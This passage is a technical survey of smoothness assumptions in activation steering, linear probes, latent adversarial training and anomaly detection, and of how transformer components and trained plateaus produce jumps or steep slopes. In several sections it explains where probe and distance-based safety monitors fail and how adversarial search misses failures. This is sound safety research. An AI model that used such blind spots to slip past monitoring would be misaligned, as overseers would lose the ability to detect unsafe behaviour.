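# Smoothness assumptions in activation-based alignment methods, and what happens when they fail

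## What smoothness means and where four methods rely on it

Activation-based alignment methods control or monitor a large language model by changing or reading its activations, the numbers it computes internally, rather than its prompts or finished text. Alignment here means getting a model to behave as its developers and users intend, for example by refusing dangerous requests or answering truthfully. Activation steering adds a vector to the activations to change what the model writes. Linear probes read a concept from the activations. Latent adversarial training disturbs the activations during training so that the model learns to behave well despite the disturbance. Anomaly detection flags unusual activations.

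All four methods depend on some form of smoothness, meaning that nearby internal states lead to similar behaviour and that behaviour changes gradually as the state changes. If behaviour instead stays constant across large regions and changes abruptly between them, a small change to the state might have no effect while a slightly larger one has far too much, and a monitor might barely distinguish a safe state from a dangerous one. "Smooth" can refer to at least four mathematical properties, and a model can have one without the others.

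### Activations and perturbations

Most language models are transformers, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) breaks this process into five steps. A tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens and gives each an identifying number. The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, which mix in information from the rest of the text. The model then uses the last vector to compute a score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities. Finally, it selects a token, adds it to the text and starts again.

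An activation is the vector that the model holds for one token at one layer. In GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model that served in early steering experiments, it has 1,600 entries. Layers add to the activation instead of replacing it. If h is the activation entering a layer, the layer computes

a = h + Attention(Norm(h))

h_next = a + MLP(Norm(a))

Attention brings in information from other tokens, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that processes each token separately, and Norm rescales a vector to a standard size. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Each layer adds its output to this sum, so a vector added at a middle layer stays in it until the end. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) therefore split the vector's effect on the final activation into the vector itself and a remainder containing all the changes it causes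 in the later layers' outputs.

A perturbation is a change δ to an activation, after which the rest of the model runs as usual. We write f_q(h) for the output when the prompt is q and the activation at the chosen place is h. The notation includes the prompt because later layers also use the activations of its other tokens. The output can be a logit, a probability or the activation at the next layer, and the choice matters a good deal.

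### Four properties

Continuity rules out jumps. For every tolerance ε > 0 there is a distance η > 0 such that

‖f(h + δ) − f(h)‖ < ε whenever ‖δ‖ < η,

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The condition puts no limit on how fast the output moves: a curve that climbs from 0 to 1 over a billionth of a unit is continuous. Knowing that a model is continuous therefore helps an engineer very little. A discontinuity is more informative, because at such a point no perturbation is small enough to be safe.

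The Lipschitz constant measures steepness. Over a given region it is the smallest number L for which

‖f(h₁) − f(h₂)‖ ≤ L‖h₁ − h₂‖

holds for every pair of activations. If f is a probability and L is 5, moving the activation by 0.01 shifts the probability by at most 0.05. Whether 5 counts as small depends on the size of the moves that a method makes, and on units, since multiplying all activations by ten divides L by ten.

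Local linearity is about prediction. The Jacobian J(h) is the matrix of first derivatives, which gives the change in each output for a tiny change in each input. A function is locally linear within radius r, to tolerance τ, if

‖f(h + δ) − f(h) − J(h)δ‖ ≤ τ for all ‖δ‖ ≤ r.

The claim must state both numbers, because any differentiable function passes the test when r is small enough. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) assumes that the error on the left is at most ½M‖δ‖² near the starting point, so doubling the perturbation quadruples the permitted error. The paper calls M a Lipschitz constant, but M limits how quickly the slope changes, not how steep it is. For example, a straight line with a slope of one million has a very large L but no error under this test. A gentle ripple leaves its tangent within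 a fraction of a wavelength, even though its L is small.

The fourth property compares prompts. A perturbation has the same response on different inputs if

f_q(h + δ) − f_q(h) ≈ f_q′(h′ + δ) − f_q′(h′)

for prompts q and q′ with activations h and h′. For very small δ this comes down to the two Jacobians being alike. A model could be perfectly predictable around each activation and still respond differently around each one.

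Skifstad and colleagues refer to local linearity in their paper's title, but much of their evidence comes from comparing one layer's Jacobian at activations from different prompts. Their steering method needs these Jacobians to agree because it calculates its control settings once, around an average activation, and reuses them on every later prompt. Agreement at sampled points is a weaker condition than linearity between them. If the Jacobian were identical everywhere along the path from one activation to another, the layer would be exactly linear along that path, but if it is only known to match at the two ends, the layer's output could still change sharply between them.

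### A worked curve

Suppose that a model shows some behaviour, such as refusing a request, with probability

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−20(x − 1))),

where x is how far someone has pushed the activation along a fixed direction. This is the logistic function of 20(x − 1). The slope at x = 0 is about 4 × 10⁻⁸, and a first-order prediction extends that slope in a straight line.

| Push x | Probability | First-order prediction of the probability from x = 0 | Log-odds |
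|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000000002 | 0.000000002 | −20 |
| 0.8 | 0.018 | 0.00000004 | −4 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.00000004 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.98 | 0.00000005 | 4 |

At x = 1.2 the straight line predicts a chance of about one in twenty million, but the true figure is 98%. Yet the curve is continuous, and its Lipschitz constant is only 5, the slope at x = 1. With a tolerance of 0.01, the first-order prediction from x = 0 holds out to a radius of about 0.77, whereas around x = 1 the same tolerance allows a radius of only about 0.04. An experimenter who tested small pushes from the starting point would therefore find an excellent linear fit over three quarters of the distance to the switch, and no sign of the switch itself. The quadratic error bound is valid but uninformative here. For this curve M is about 38, so the bound allows an error of nearly 28 at x = 1.2, although the quantity being predicted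 lies between 0 and 1.

The last column shows the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which equal 20(x − 1) and are exactly linear in x. Two readings near zero would therefore be enough to locate the switch. If the model chooses between two tokens and always writes the more likely one, its text changes discontinuously at x = 1. Along one path, the same model is linear in its log-odds, steep in its probabilities and discontinuous in its text, so a description of its response as "sharp" should specify which output is meant.

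The comparison between prompts has the same dependence. Let a second prompt have log-odds 20(x − 1.5). A push changes the log-odds of both prompts by the same amount at every x. But at x = 1.2, the behaviour appears 98% of the time on the first prompt and about 0.25% on the second.

The final step of a real model has this form. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) gives the probability of a next token y as proportional to exp(λᵀγ(y)), where λ is the model's final representation of the prompt and γ(y) is a fixed vector for the token. The log-odds between tokens y and y′ are then λᵀ(γ(y) − γ(y′)). Adding αv to λ shifts these log-odds by α·vᵀ(γ(y) − γ(y′)), which is exactly proportional to α.

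Park and colleagues prove a matching result for concepts such as English versus French. If a concept has a vector of the kind they define, adding more of it to the final representation steadily raises the probability of that concept without changing the probability of concepts that can vary independently of it. But steering usually acts in the middle layers, and the theorem doesn't cover the attention, MLP and normalization steps that the perturbation must still pass through.

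### What each method assumes

The standard recipe for steering comes from Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. They run two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtract one set of activations from the other, and add a multiple of the difference while the model processes an unrelated prompt. This changes an activation h to h + αv, where v is the steering vector and α is the coefficient. They explicitly assume that the direction for something like love versus hate stays "approximately the *same* across a broad class of inputs". They also write that raising the coefficient steers more intensely, but they don't claim that the effect is proportional. They found the coefficient by search, usually between 3 and 20. Practitioners assume proportionality when they tune α on a few prompts and trust the same value, or one between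 the values they tested, on all other prompts.

Steering is based on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. Park and colleagues distinguish three versions of it: that differences between paired words, such as "king" and "queen", are all parallel; that a linear probe can measure the concept; and that adding a vector can change the concept and nothing else. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) also treats it as a family of hypotheses, which differ in which representations count as the same.

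Braun ranks the ways a direction can relate to a concept by strength. In the weakest case, the direction only correlates with the concept in some contexts. A direction may also keep its meaning across contexts and languages, grow steadily in effect with its length, and leave other concepts unchanged. Braun judges it "almost certainly false" that every feature of a transformer language model meets all these conditions, though some features come close enough over a useful range for steering to work. Leaving other concepts unchanged can be geometrically impossible. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives the example of three independent concepts in a two-dimensional space, which cannot all be perpendicular to each other, so pushing on one moves at least one of the others.

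Linear probes started out as measuring instruments. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) compared them to thermometers. They trained a simple classifier, softmax(Wh + b), on the activations h of one layer at a time, leaving the model itself unchanged. For a yes-or-no concept, the probe checks whether wᵀh + b is above zero, which draws a flat boundary through activation space. Alain and Bengio measured how well a flat boundary worked instead of assuming that it would. In the image classifier ResNet-50, the error fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last.

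Using a probe as a monitor assumes smoothness, because the probe's boundary must still separate inputs with the concept from inputs without it on data the probe never saw in training. The probe's score is smooth by construction, since a perturbation δ to the activation changes it by at most ‖w‖·‖δ‖, where w is the probe's weight vector. So if the model's behaviour flips over a very short distance in activation space, the score barely changes.

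Latent adversarial training searches for trouble in the neighbourhood of ordinary activations. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, define it by the objective

min over θ of Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of loss(g(hᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ).

Here g is the part of the model above the chosen layer, yᵢ is the correct output and θ is the model's weights. The inner search looks for the perturbation within a ball of radius ε that makes the model perform worst, and the outer step adjusts the weights so that the model performs well despite it. Casper and colleagues hypothesize that failures that are hard to trigger through inputs may be easier to trigger through activations. They acknowledge that some activations in the ball correspond to no real input, which they count as an advantage, and that they know of no principled way to interpret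 or choose the perturbation size. They also assume, without saying so, that the ball is large enough to contain the dangerous cases and that following the gradient will find them.

On the worked curve, the search can fail even when the ball is large enough. Suppose it starts at x = 0 with a radius of 1.2, and the behaviour counts as the failure. An adversary that maximizes the loss on the correct answer is maximizing −log(1 − p), whose slope at the start is about 4 × 10⁻⁸. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the slopes in irrelevant directions would swamp it. An adversary that targets the bad behaviour directly maximizes log p, whose slope at the start is 20. Casper and colleagues used loss-maximizing adversaries in their experiments and left targeted ones to later work.

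*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), motivates anomaly detection with the example of a diamond in a vault. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge.) A machine-learning system predicts what the vault's cameras will show. It may predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because someone will tamper with the cameras. The picture is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires looking inside the system.

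Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested several detectors for such differences. One of the simplest records the mean μ and covariance Σ of activations on trusted data and scores each new activation by its Mahalanobis distance,

d(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)),

which is the distance from the mean in units of the spread that normal data show in each direction. They state the hypothesis that anomalous examples produce statistical outliers in the network's behaviour. A usable alarm also needs the converse, that normal reasoning about an unfamiliar subject stays close to the mean.

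The table writes each assumption as a condition and separates what these papers state from what only the procedure implies.

| Method | Condition | Stated | Implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | f_q(h + αv) − f_q(h) ≈ αc, with the same c for every prompt q | The direction keeps its meaning across many inputs, and a larger α steers more intensely | The effect is proportional to α and equal across prompts |
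| Linear probe used as a monitor | wᵀh + b > 0 when the concept is present, and < 0 when it is absent | None: separability is the quantity under measurement | The same flat boundary works on new inputs |
| Latent adversarial training | Each dangerous activation h* has ‖h* − h‖ ≤ ε for some training activation h, and gradient steps reach a loss close to the maximum in the ball | Failures may be easier to trigger through activations than through inputs | The radius is large enough, and the gradient leads to the worst case |
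| Anomaly detection | d(h) ≤ t when the model computes its answer in the normal way, and d(h) > t when it does not | Anomalous cases are statistical outliers | Normal computation stays within t, even on unfamiliar subjects |

Steering requires the most smoothness, because the response must be linear over the full length of the steering vector and the same across prompts. Latent adversarial training can work with a curved response, as long as the initial gradient points towards unsafe outputs. A small Lipschitz constant L would also extend its protection, because if the output at an activation is a margin m from unsafe, it stays safe within a radius of m/L around that activation.

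The two monitoring methods, probes and distance scores, give similar readings for similar activations, so neither can be reliable where behaviour changes steeply between similar activations. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) reports such changes at the narrow boundaries between regions where perturbations barely change the output (plateaus).

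## Which parts of a transformer can produce jumps

The abrupt changes at plateau boundaries could be true jumps or steep slopes, and we can largely tell which from a model's architecture, without running experiments. In a dense transformer, which uses all its weights on every token, each step from an activation to the next-token probabilities is continuous. True jumps occur in two places: where a mixture-of-experts model selects which of its sub-networks to run, and where any model chooses a single token.

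### Normalization

An activation entering a layer first meets the Norm step. Many models use RMSNorm, which (leaving out its learned scale factors) computes

N(h) = √d · h/‖h‖,

where d is the number of entries in h. Multiplying h by a positive number c leaves the result unchanged, so N(ch) = N(h). Differentiating both sides with respect to h gives c·J(ch) = J(h), or J(ch) = J(h)/c. An activation ten times as long therefore responds a tenth as strongly to the same small perturbation. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, give the full Jacobian:

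J(h) = (√d/‖h‖) · (I − hhᵀ/‖h‖²).

The bracketed term removes the component of a perturbation along h, because changing the length of h does not change its direction. The factor in front scales the rest.

Normalization alone makes the response to steering nonlinear. Suppose an activation has length 100 and the steering vector is perpendicular to it. A steering vector of length 10 turns the activation by about 6 degrees, one of length 100 by 45 degrees, and one of length 1,000 by 84 degrees. Lengthening the vector further hardly changes the input to the next attention or MLP step.

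The formula jumps at h = 0, since two tiny vectors on opposite sides of zero map to opposite points. Implementations prevent this by adding a small constant ε under the square root. The older LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the entries first, so its sensitivity depends on their spread instead of their overall size. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) illustrates this with the vector [100, 100, 100], where LayerNorm is most sensitive because the vector is long but has no spread. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) shows that the sensitivity, again leaving out the learned scale, never exceeds 1/√ε, which is about 316 for the common choice ε = 10⁻⁵. Normalization is thus continuous, and steep only for unusually small or uniform activations.

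### Attention

Attention gives each token a weighted average of information from the tokens it can attend to. It computes a score for each of those tokens from the product of two activations, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. With two tokens scored s₁ and s₂, the weight on the first is 1/(1 + e^(−(s₁ − s₂))), the same logistic function as in the worked curve. If the learned parameters make the score difference change by 20 for each unit of push, the weight follows that curve exactly.

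*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that no single Lipschitz constant covers every possible input to dot-product self-attention. For a one-dimensional example, suppose one token has activation x, two others have activations R and −R, and each attention score is the product of two activations. At x = 0, all three attention weights are equal and the first token's output is zero. The slope of that output with respect to x is 1/3 + 2R²/3, which is 1 for R = 1, 67 for R = 10 and 6,667 for R = 100. The further apart the other two activations are, the faster a small change in x shifts the weight onto one of them.

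Normalization keeps attention's inputs within a bounded range, and on such a range a finite constant does exist. But Kim and colleagues warn that it may be too large to be useful. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, put a number on it. For n tokens with activations no longer than R, their bound for a single attention head is

L ≤ √3 · ‖V‖ · √(‖A‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n),

where V is the matrix that transforms the averaged activations and A the one that produces the scores. The bound grows with the square root of the text's length. On passages of up to 100 tokens, the local constant in BERT, an early language model, grew more slowly, at about n^(1/4), while inputs built to be difficult reached the square-root rate. In the trained GPT-2, growth was sometimes faster than the square root, apparently because longer passages also had larger activations. Extending either rate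 to the far longer texts that current models process is guesswork.

### Feed-forward layers

The MLP consists of units called neurons. With the ReLU function, each contributes

w_out · max(0, w_inᵀh + b),

so it is off on one side of a flat boundary and active on the other. At the boundary its contribution is zero from both sides, so the output does not jump. The Jacobian does, by the matrix w_out·w_inᵀ, which puts a kink in the response.

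*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) describes networks in terms of these boundaries. In a network made only of such layers, the boundaries divide the activation space into many-sided regions called polytopes, and within each one the network is exactly linear apart from a constant. A string of ones and zeros recording which neurons are on identifies each region. The strings for neighbouring regions differ in one digit, so the network transforms activations in similar ways in both regions unless the corresponding neuron has unusually large weights.

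If boundaries mark changes of meaning, they should be denser between activations from different kinds of input. Black and colleagues tested this on InceptionV1, an image classifier, measuring density as the number of differing digits divided by the distance between two activations. Boundaries were slightly denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The difference grew in later layers and was absent before training. They also predicted that, as they rescaled an activation, the classifier's answer would change where boundaries were dense. This was only partly true. They found a dense band between the activation and zero, but the answer also changed far outside it, where boundaries were sparse. Counting boundaries is therefore a poor way to find where behaviour switches. The plateaus seen in language models also seem to be much larger than single polytopes.

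Two neurons are enough to build a steep change. The function

K·max(0, x − 1) − K·max(0, x − 1 − 1/K)

is 0 up to x = 1, climbs to 1 over a distance of 1/K, and then stays flat. With K = 1,000 the climb takes a thousandth of a unit. The architecture permits any K, and training determines which values occur.

Newer models mostly use smooth alternatives to ReLU, such as GELU and SwiGLU. SwiGLU computes W_down(SiLU(W_gate h) ⊙ W_up h), where SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)) and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Because both factors can grow with h, doubling a large input can quadruple the output. Unlike a ReLU layer, SwiGLU therefore has no global Lipschitz constant, and it relies on the preceding normalization to keep its input in range. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model with SwiGLU, Jaca and colleagues found that the MLP at every layer stretched perturbations along its most sensitive direction.

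### Expert routing

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single MLP with many, called experts. A router scores each expert by a dot product with the activation, runs the k experts with the highest scores, and adds up their outputs using softmax weights. The design is common in open models. *Routes of Reasoning* (2026) reports that Gemma-4-26B-A4B and Qwen3-30B-A3B select 8 of 128 experts in each layer, and GPT-OSS-120B selects 4 of 128.

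Suppose the router runs only one of two experts. Along some direction that matters for behaviour, expert A outputs +1 and expert B outputs −1.

| Score of A minus score of B | Output when only the top expert runs | Output when softmax blends both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +0.46 |
| 0.001 | +1 | +0.0005 |
| −0.001 | −1 | −0.0005 |
| −1 | −1 | −0.46 |

Moving the score difference by 0.002 changes the first output by 2 and the second by 0.001. Even a move of a billionth would change the first output by 2, as long as it crossed zero. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes this switch as a practical problem in training, where tiny numerical differences between two programs can send a token to different experts.

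Selecting more experts makes the jump smaller. At a tie, the old and new experts have equal scores and therefore the same weight g, so swapping them changes the output by g(E_new − E_old), which is zero only where both experts give the same output. Because g is the smallest of the k selected experts' weights, it is at most 1/k. With eight experts selected, a single swap changes the layer's output by at most an eighth of the difference between the two experts' outputs.

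In *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) took smaller and smaller steps across a routing boundary in a small image model with 32 experts, and the difference in output did not shrink to zero. They also proved that an activation drifting at random will eventually reach a boundary, and that the first one it reaches will almost certainly be a tie between two experts.

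Real activations lie close to ties between experts. In the models that *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) examined, the median gap between the last expert selected and the first one rejected was 0.047 to 0.078, so the router's odds for the two differed by only 5 to 8 percent. Rounding errors can reverse their order. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025), Ma, Zhang and colleagues ran the same weights of Qwen3-30B-A3B on two software engines. About 10% of routing decisions differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer.

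Most of these swaps do little harm. The two engines' next-token distributions differed by a KL divergence (a standard measure of the gap between two distributions) of only about 0.0015, against 0.0006 for a dense model. When Ma and colleagues forced the second engine to reuse the first one's experts, the figure fell to 0.00075, so routing explained most of the excess. *Detecting a Route Flip Is Easier Than Knowing Whether to Fix It* (Gu, 2026) measured a larger disturbance by simulating 4-bit storage of the attention cache in OLMoE. Changed routing accounted for about 31% of the resulting loss in prediction quality, a net figure because harmful and helpful swaps nearly cancelled. A narrow score gap predicted moderately well whether a swap would occur, but was no better than chance at predicting whether it would do harm.

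Many small jumps can also add up to what looks like a gradual change. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), pushing the router towards an expert associated with time words raised the probability of such words from 0.17 to 0.49 at full strength, and the shifts depended on the size of the push. A response that changes gradually when averaged over prompts may still jump on individual prompts.

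Routing matters for steering because the router takes the steered activation as input. *RARE* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) found that a vector meant to change behaviour also sends tokens to different experts, and that restoring the original routing recovers much of the vector's effect. Its method keeps the router's scores exactly the same by removing every component of the vector that would change them. With 128 experts, this removes at most 128 of the vector's thousands of dimensions. Later routers still receive altered activations, so the method also records router scores from a run without steering and reuses them at selected later layers. Across six models, average accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, rose from 41.0% to 58.6%, and success at editing facts rose from 16.8% to 96.3%.

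Routing causes a different problem for latent adversarial training, which uses gradients to search for perturbations. *Router Drift Control* (2026) notes that standard gradient calculations treat the selected experts as fixed. The gradients are therefore valid only away from a routing boundary, and they don't show when a slightly larger perturbation would make the router select another expert.

Tran Huu and colleagues tested a way to remove the jumps. Their method also uses experts that score just below the cut-off, with weights that fade to zero, so no expert enters or leaves abruptly. On the WikiText-103 text collection, this lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 35.5 to 34.4, while using about 2.5 experts per token instead of 2. A version that returned to strict selection, and therefore to jumps, by the end of training reached 34.6, so the extra computation explains only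 part of the gain. They did not test steering or monitoring on the smoothed models.

### Choosing a token

Greedy decoding always picks the token with the highest score, so its output jumps where the top two scores tie, as on the worked curve. This happens in both dense and mixture-of-experts models. Each chosen token feeds into every later step, so changing one token can change the rest of the text.

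Jaca and colleagues followed this process in a reasoning model by slightly perturbing the vectors for the prompt's tokens. Within one forward pass, the disturbance in the middle layers grew almost exactly in proportion to the initial perturbation. During generation, however, about 90% of the pairs of runs produced identical text for a while, then differed at one token and separated rapidly. Limiting attention to a window of recent tokens sometimes prevented this separation. When the window was of intermediate length, identical new tokens filled it before any token choice flipped, so the model could no longer attend to the perturbed prompt.

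Ordinary rounding is enough to make a model's output jump to different text. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, compared two 16-bit number formats on identical hardware and found that 49% to 100% of prompts produced different text, depending on the model and test. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that 32-bit arithmetic nearly eliminates such variation.

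When a dense model's output is sampled from its token probabilities, the probability of any complete text is continuous because it is a product of continuous next-token probabilities. A single draw can still flip to a different token and change the text that follows. Sampling rules that discard all but the most likely tokens bring back a hard cut-off. A steering experiment that scores whole texts therefore measures the model's response together with these sampling effects, whereas next-token log-odds measure only the model's response.

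### Built-in jumps and learned slopes

A composition of continuous functions is continuous, so a dense model with the usual constant ε in its normalization cannot jump within a single forward pass, except by rounding. Rounding steps are small, about 0.0005 for 16-bit numbers between 0.5 and 1. Any larger apparent jump in such a model must be a steep but continuous change, which finer measurements would show.

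The slope can still be very steep, because Lipschitz constants multiply from layer to layer. If each of 30 layers could double a perturbation, together they could enlarge it at most about a billion times. The actual increase may be smaller because the most sensitive directions of successive layers need not line up. A dense model's weights determine whether it has sharp boundaries and where, and the plateaus that models learn depend particularly on the feed-forward layers. Further training could in principle flatten these slopes. In a mixture-of-experts model, training could reduce the jumps only by bringing the outputs of competing experts closer together wherever their scores tie. The alternatives are to change the selection rule or hold the routing fixed.

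## Flat regions and steep boundaries in activation space

The architecture of a dense transformer puts almost no limit on how sharply the output can change with an activation, so only experiments can show how sharply it changes in a trained model. Researchers usually move one activation gradually towards another and record how the output changes. In most models they have examined, the output barely changes at first, then changes quickly over a short stretch, and then barely changes again.

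### The interpolation experiment

*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, by Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, describes a simple version with two prompts, p_A and p_B:

1. Run the model on each prompt and save the last token's activation after the first layer. Call these activations A and B.
2. Pick a number α between 0 and 1 and compute A + α(B − A), a point on the straight line from A to B.
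3. Run the model on p_A again, but replace the last token's activation after the first layer with this point. Researchers call such a replacement patching.
4. After the final layer, measure how far the last token's activation has moved from its value in the unmodified run.
5. Repeat for 50 evenly spaced values of α.

If F stands for the rest of the model, running on p_A with its other tokens unchanged, the distance is

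d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖.

The plots show d(α)/d(1), which starts at 0 and ends at 1. A linear model would give a straight line with slope 1. Any other curve has the same total rise over the same path, so its slope must exceed 1 somewhere. At a slope of 10, the whole change would take a tenth of the path. Neighbouring points are about 0.02 apart, so a change entirely between two of them would appear as a slope of 49. From the curve alone, such a slope could be a true jump, but the architecture of a dense model rules that out.

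Some of the curvature comes from the path itself. If A and B have equal length and are perpendicular, their midpoint is 29% shorter than either of them. Normalization keeps only the activation's direction, which turns twice as fast at the midpoint as at the ends. If the output changed in proportion to the angle, the steepest slope would be about 1.27. Janiak and colleagues argue that most such lines stay close to the sphere on which activations roughly lie. This isn't true for perpendicular activations, but even for them the effect is far too small to explain slopes of 10. Several later experiments avoid the effect by rotating the activation at constant length.

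The choice of prompts affects what the far end of the path represents. If the prompts differ only in their last word, all tokens before that word have identical activations, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Patching in B then exactly reproduces the ordinary run on p_B. With two unrelated prompts, patching in B puts the last token of one text into the context of another, a combination that neither prompt produces.

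### Effects of training, size and similarity

One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text with "in" in place of "very". In Alibaba's Qwen2-0.5B, the curve for this pair had two flat stretches with a sharp rise between them. The model's most likely next word is "quiet" for the first prompt and "a" for the second. The difference between the logits of these two words followed a similar curve, so the distance reflected a change in what the model would write.

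Similar prompts gave a different result. For two sentences about a dusty book, one ending in "a cloud of mist" and the other in "a cloud of dust", the curve was close to a straight line. Janiak and colleagues conclude that similar prompts probably share a plateau. However, dividing by d(1) hides the size of the total change. Two activations on one plateau should give nearly the same output, but a straight line shows only that the change was even, not that it was small. The contrast between similar and dissimilar pairs was weaker in the larger Qwen2 models. The researchers suggest that more capable models make more precise predictions even for very similar prompts.

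They then repeated the experiment on 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books, using Qwen2 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and OLMo models (from the Allen Institute for AI) with 1 and 7 billion. In both families, the median curve was sharper in larger models. Models with random weights gave nearly straight lines, and the curves sharpened during training. The sharpening levelled off earlier in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo than in the 7-billion one. Untrained models have the same architecture, so the boundaries must come from the learned weights.

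Sharper medians could mean that more pairs have a boundary between them or that each boundary has become narrower. Plots of flat slices through activation space suggest that both changes contribute. Each slice passed through three real activations, and each point's colour showed how closely its output matched each of the three. Before training, the colours blended smoothly. Later checkpoints showed solid patches with increasingly narrow borders, and in some slices one patch seemed to split in two.

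The plateaus have been interpreted as groups of prompts with similar meaning, but the evidence offered for this is thin. Among the unrelated pairs in Qwen2-0.5B, those whose steepest slope was below 1.2 consistently ended in the same token, and those with slopes above 10 ended in different tokens. The passages in one low-slope pair ended "And when the" and "how much I am in the", which share little beyond their last word. After a single layer, an activation probably still reflects its own token more than the surrounding text, so the boundaries at this depth may separate words rather than meanings.

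The plateaus are much larger than the polytopes that Black and colleagues described. Janiak and colleagues counted how many of the 4,864 gates in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B changed sign between the two ends of a path. A gate's sign largely determines whether a neuron contributes. Typically hundreds or thousands of gates had flipped, although the output curve showed only one boundary. The count is low because it covers only one layer and misses any gate that flipped and flipped back. Most of these flips evidently had little effect on the output, or their effects cancelled.

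The workshop abstract *Boundaries of stable regions in activation space of LLMs become sharper* (2024) calls these experiments preliminary. It reports similar results for GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models. It names Gemma, Google's open model family, as an exception, but doesn't specify the version or show a curve for it.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later found plateaus in one Gemma model, Gemma-2-9B (*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, 2026). They rotated activations at layer 2 and measured the effect at the second-to-last layer. The median effect over 30 short web passages was close to zero for small rotations and much larger beyond a threshold. Models from the Qwen3, Llama, Mistral, Aya and Yi families gave consistent results. Because they didn't interpolate in a straight line between two prompts, their test doesn't explain the earlier exception, but it does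 show that the exception can't apply to every Gemma model and every kind of perturbation.

### Where the boundaries form

Experiments from 2025 on GPT-2 Large, an older model with 36 layers, show how plateaus build up inside a network. They use pairs of prompts that differ only in the last token, rotate one prompt's activation towards the other's, and record the result after every later layer. Each layer makes the flat stretches flatter and the boundary sharper. Starting the rotation at a later layer gives a gentler curve because fewer layers act on it. Over the same number of layers, early layers sharpen the curve more than late ones, but plateaus still form near the end of the model.

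No single layer has to be steep for this to happen. Let t be the position along the path, from 0 at A to 1 at B, and suppose that each layer moves it to

g(t) = 3t² − 2t³.

Both ends and the midpoint stay where they are, and the slope at the midpoint is only 1.5. The slopes multiply across layers, so the midpoint slope is 7.6 after five layers and 58 after ten. A point that starts at 0.40 moves to 0.35, 0.28, 0.20, 0.10 and then 0.03, so after five layers it has almost reached A. A point that starts at 0.60 approaches B in the same way.

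To find out which components produce the plateaus in GPT-2 Large, the experimenters froze one kind at a time, replacing its output at every layer with its average over the whole path so that it no longer responded to the interpolation. Freezing the MLPs removed the plateaus completely, whereas freezing attention changed the curves only slightly. The attention result is more informative, because freezing the MLPs would also remove an effect that began elsewhere and passed through them. It shows that plateaus can form without attention responding, although attention could in principle have produced them too, because softmax weights level off near 0 and 1. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, also attribute the effect mainly to feed-forward layers, based on their observations of newer models.

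Normalization also seems unnecessary. A version of GPT-2 Large without LayerNorm gave almost identical curves. But that model was first trained with LayerNorm and had it removed during later fine-tuning, so its MLPs may have learned to do part of what LayerNorm did. In the ordinary model, activations have somewhat smaller norms near the boundary, which makes LayerNorm more sensitive to changes in its input there.

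The Jacobians of the MLPs match this account. Their overall size, measured by the Frobenius norm, peaks at the plateau boundary, and the peak is broad in early layers and narrow in later ones. The peak also narrows in the worked example, because by the later layers most of the evenly spaced starting points have moved to one end or the other and only a few still lie where the slope is high. Neurons also switch on or off moderately more often per unit of distance at the boundary. This connection is about as loose as the one Black and colleagues found in an image classifier.

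Other kinds of neural network also become highly sensitive near the boundaries between categories. *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries* (Zavatone-Veth, Yang and Rubinfien, 2023) reports that very wide networks with random weights stretch their input space in a highly symmetric way, but training on a classification task makes them enlarge the areas along the borders between classes. A language model also classifies when it chooses the next token from a fixed vocabulary, so steep boundaries may be an ordinary result of learning to tell inputs apart.

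### Basins and barriers around natural activations

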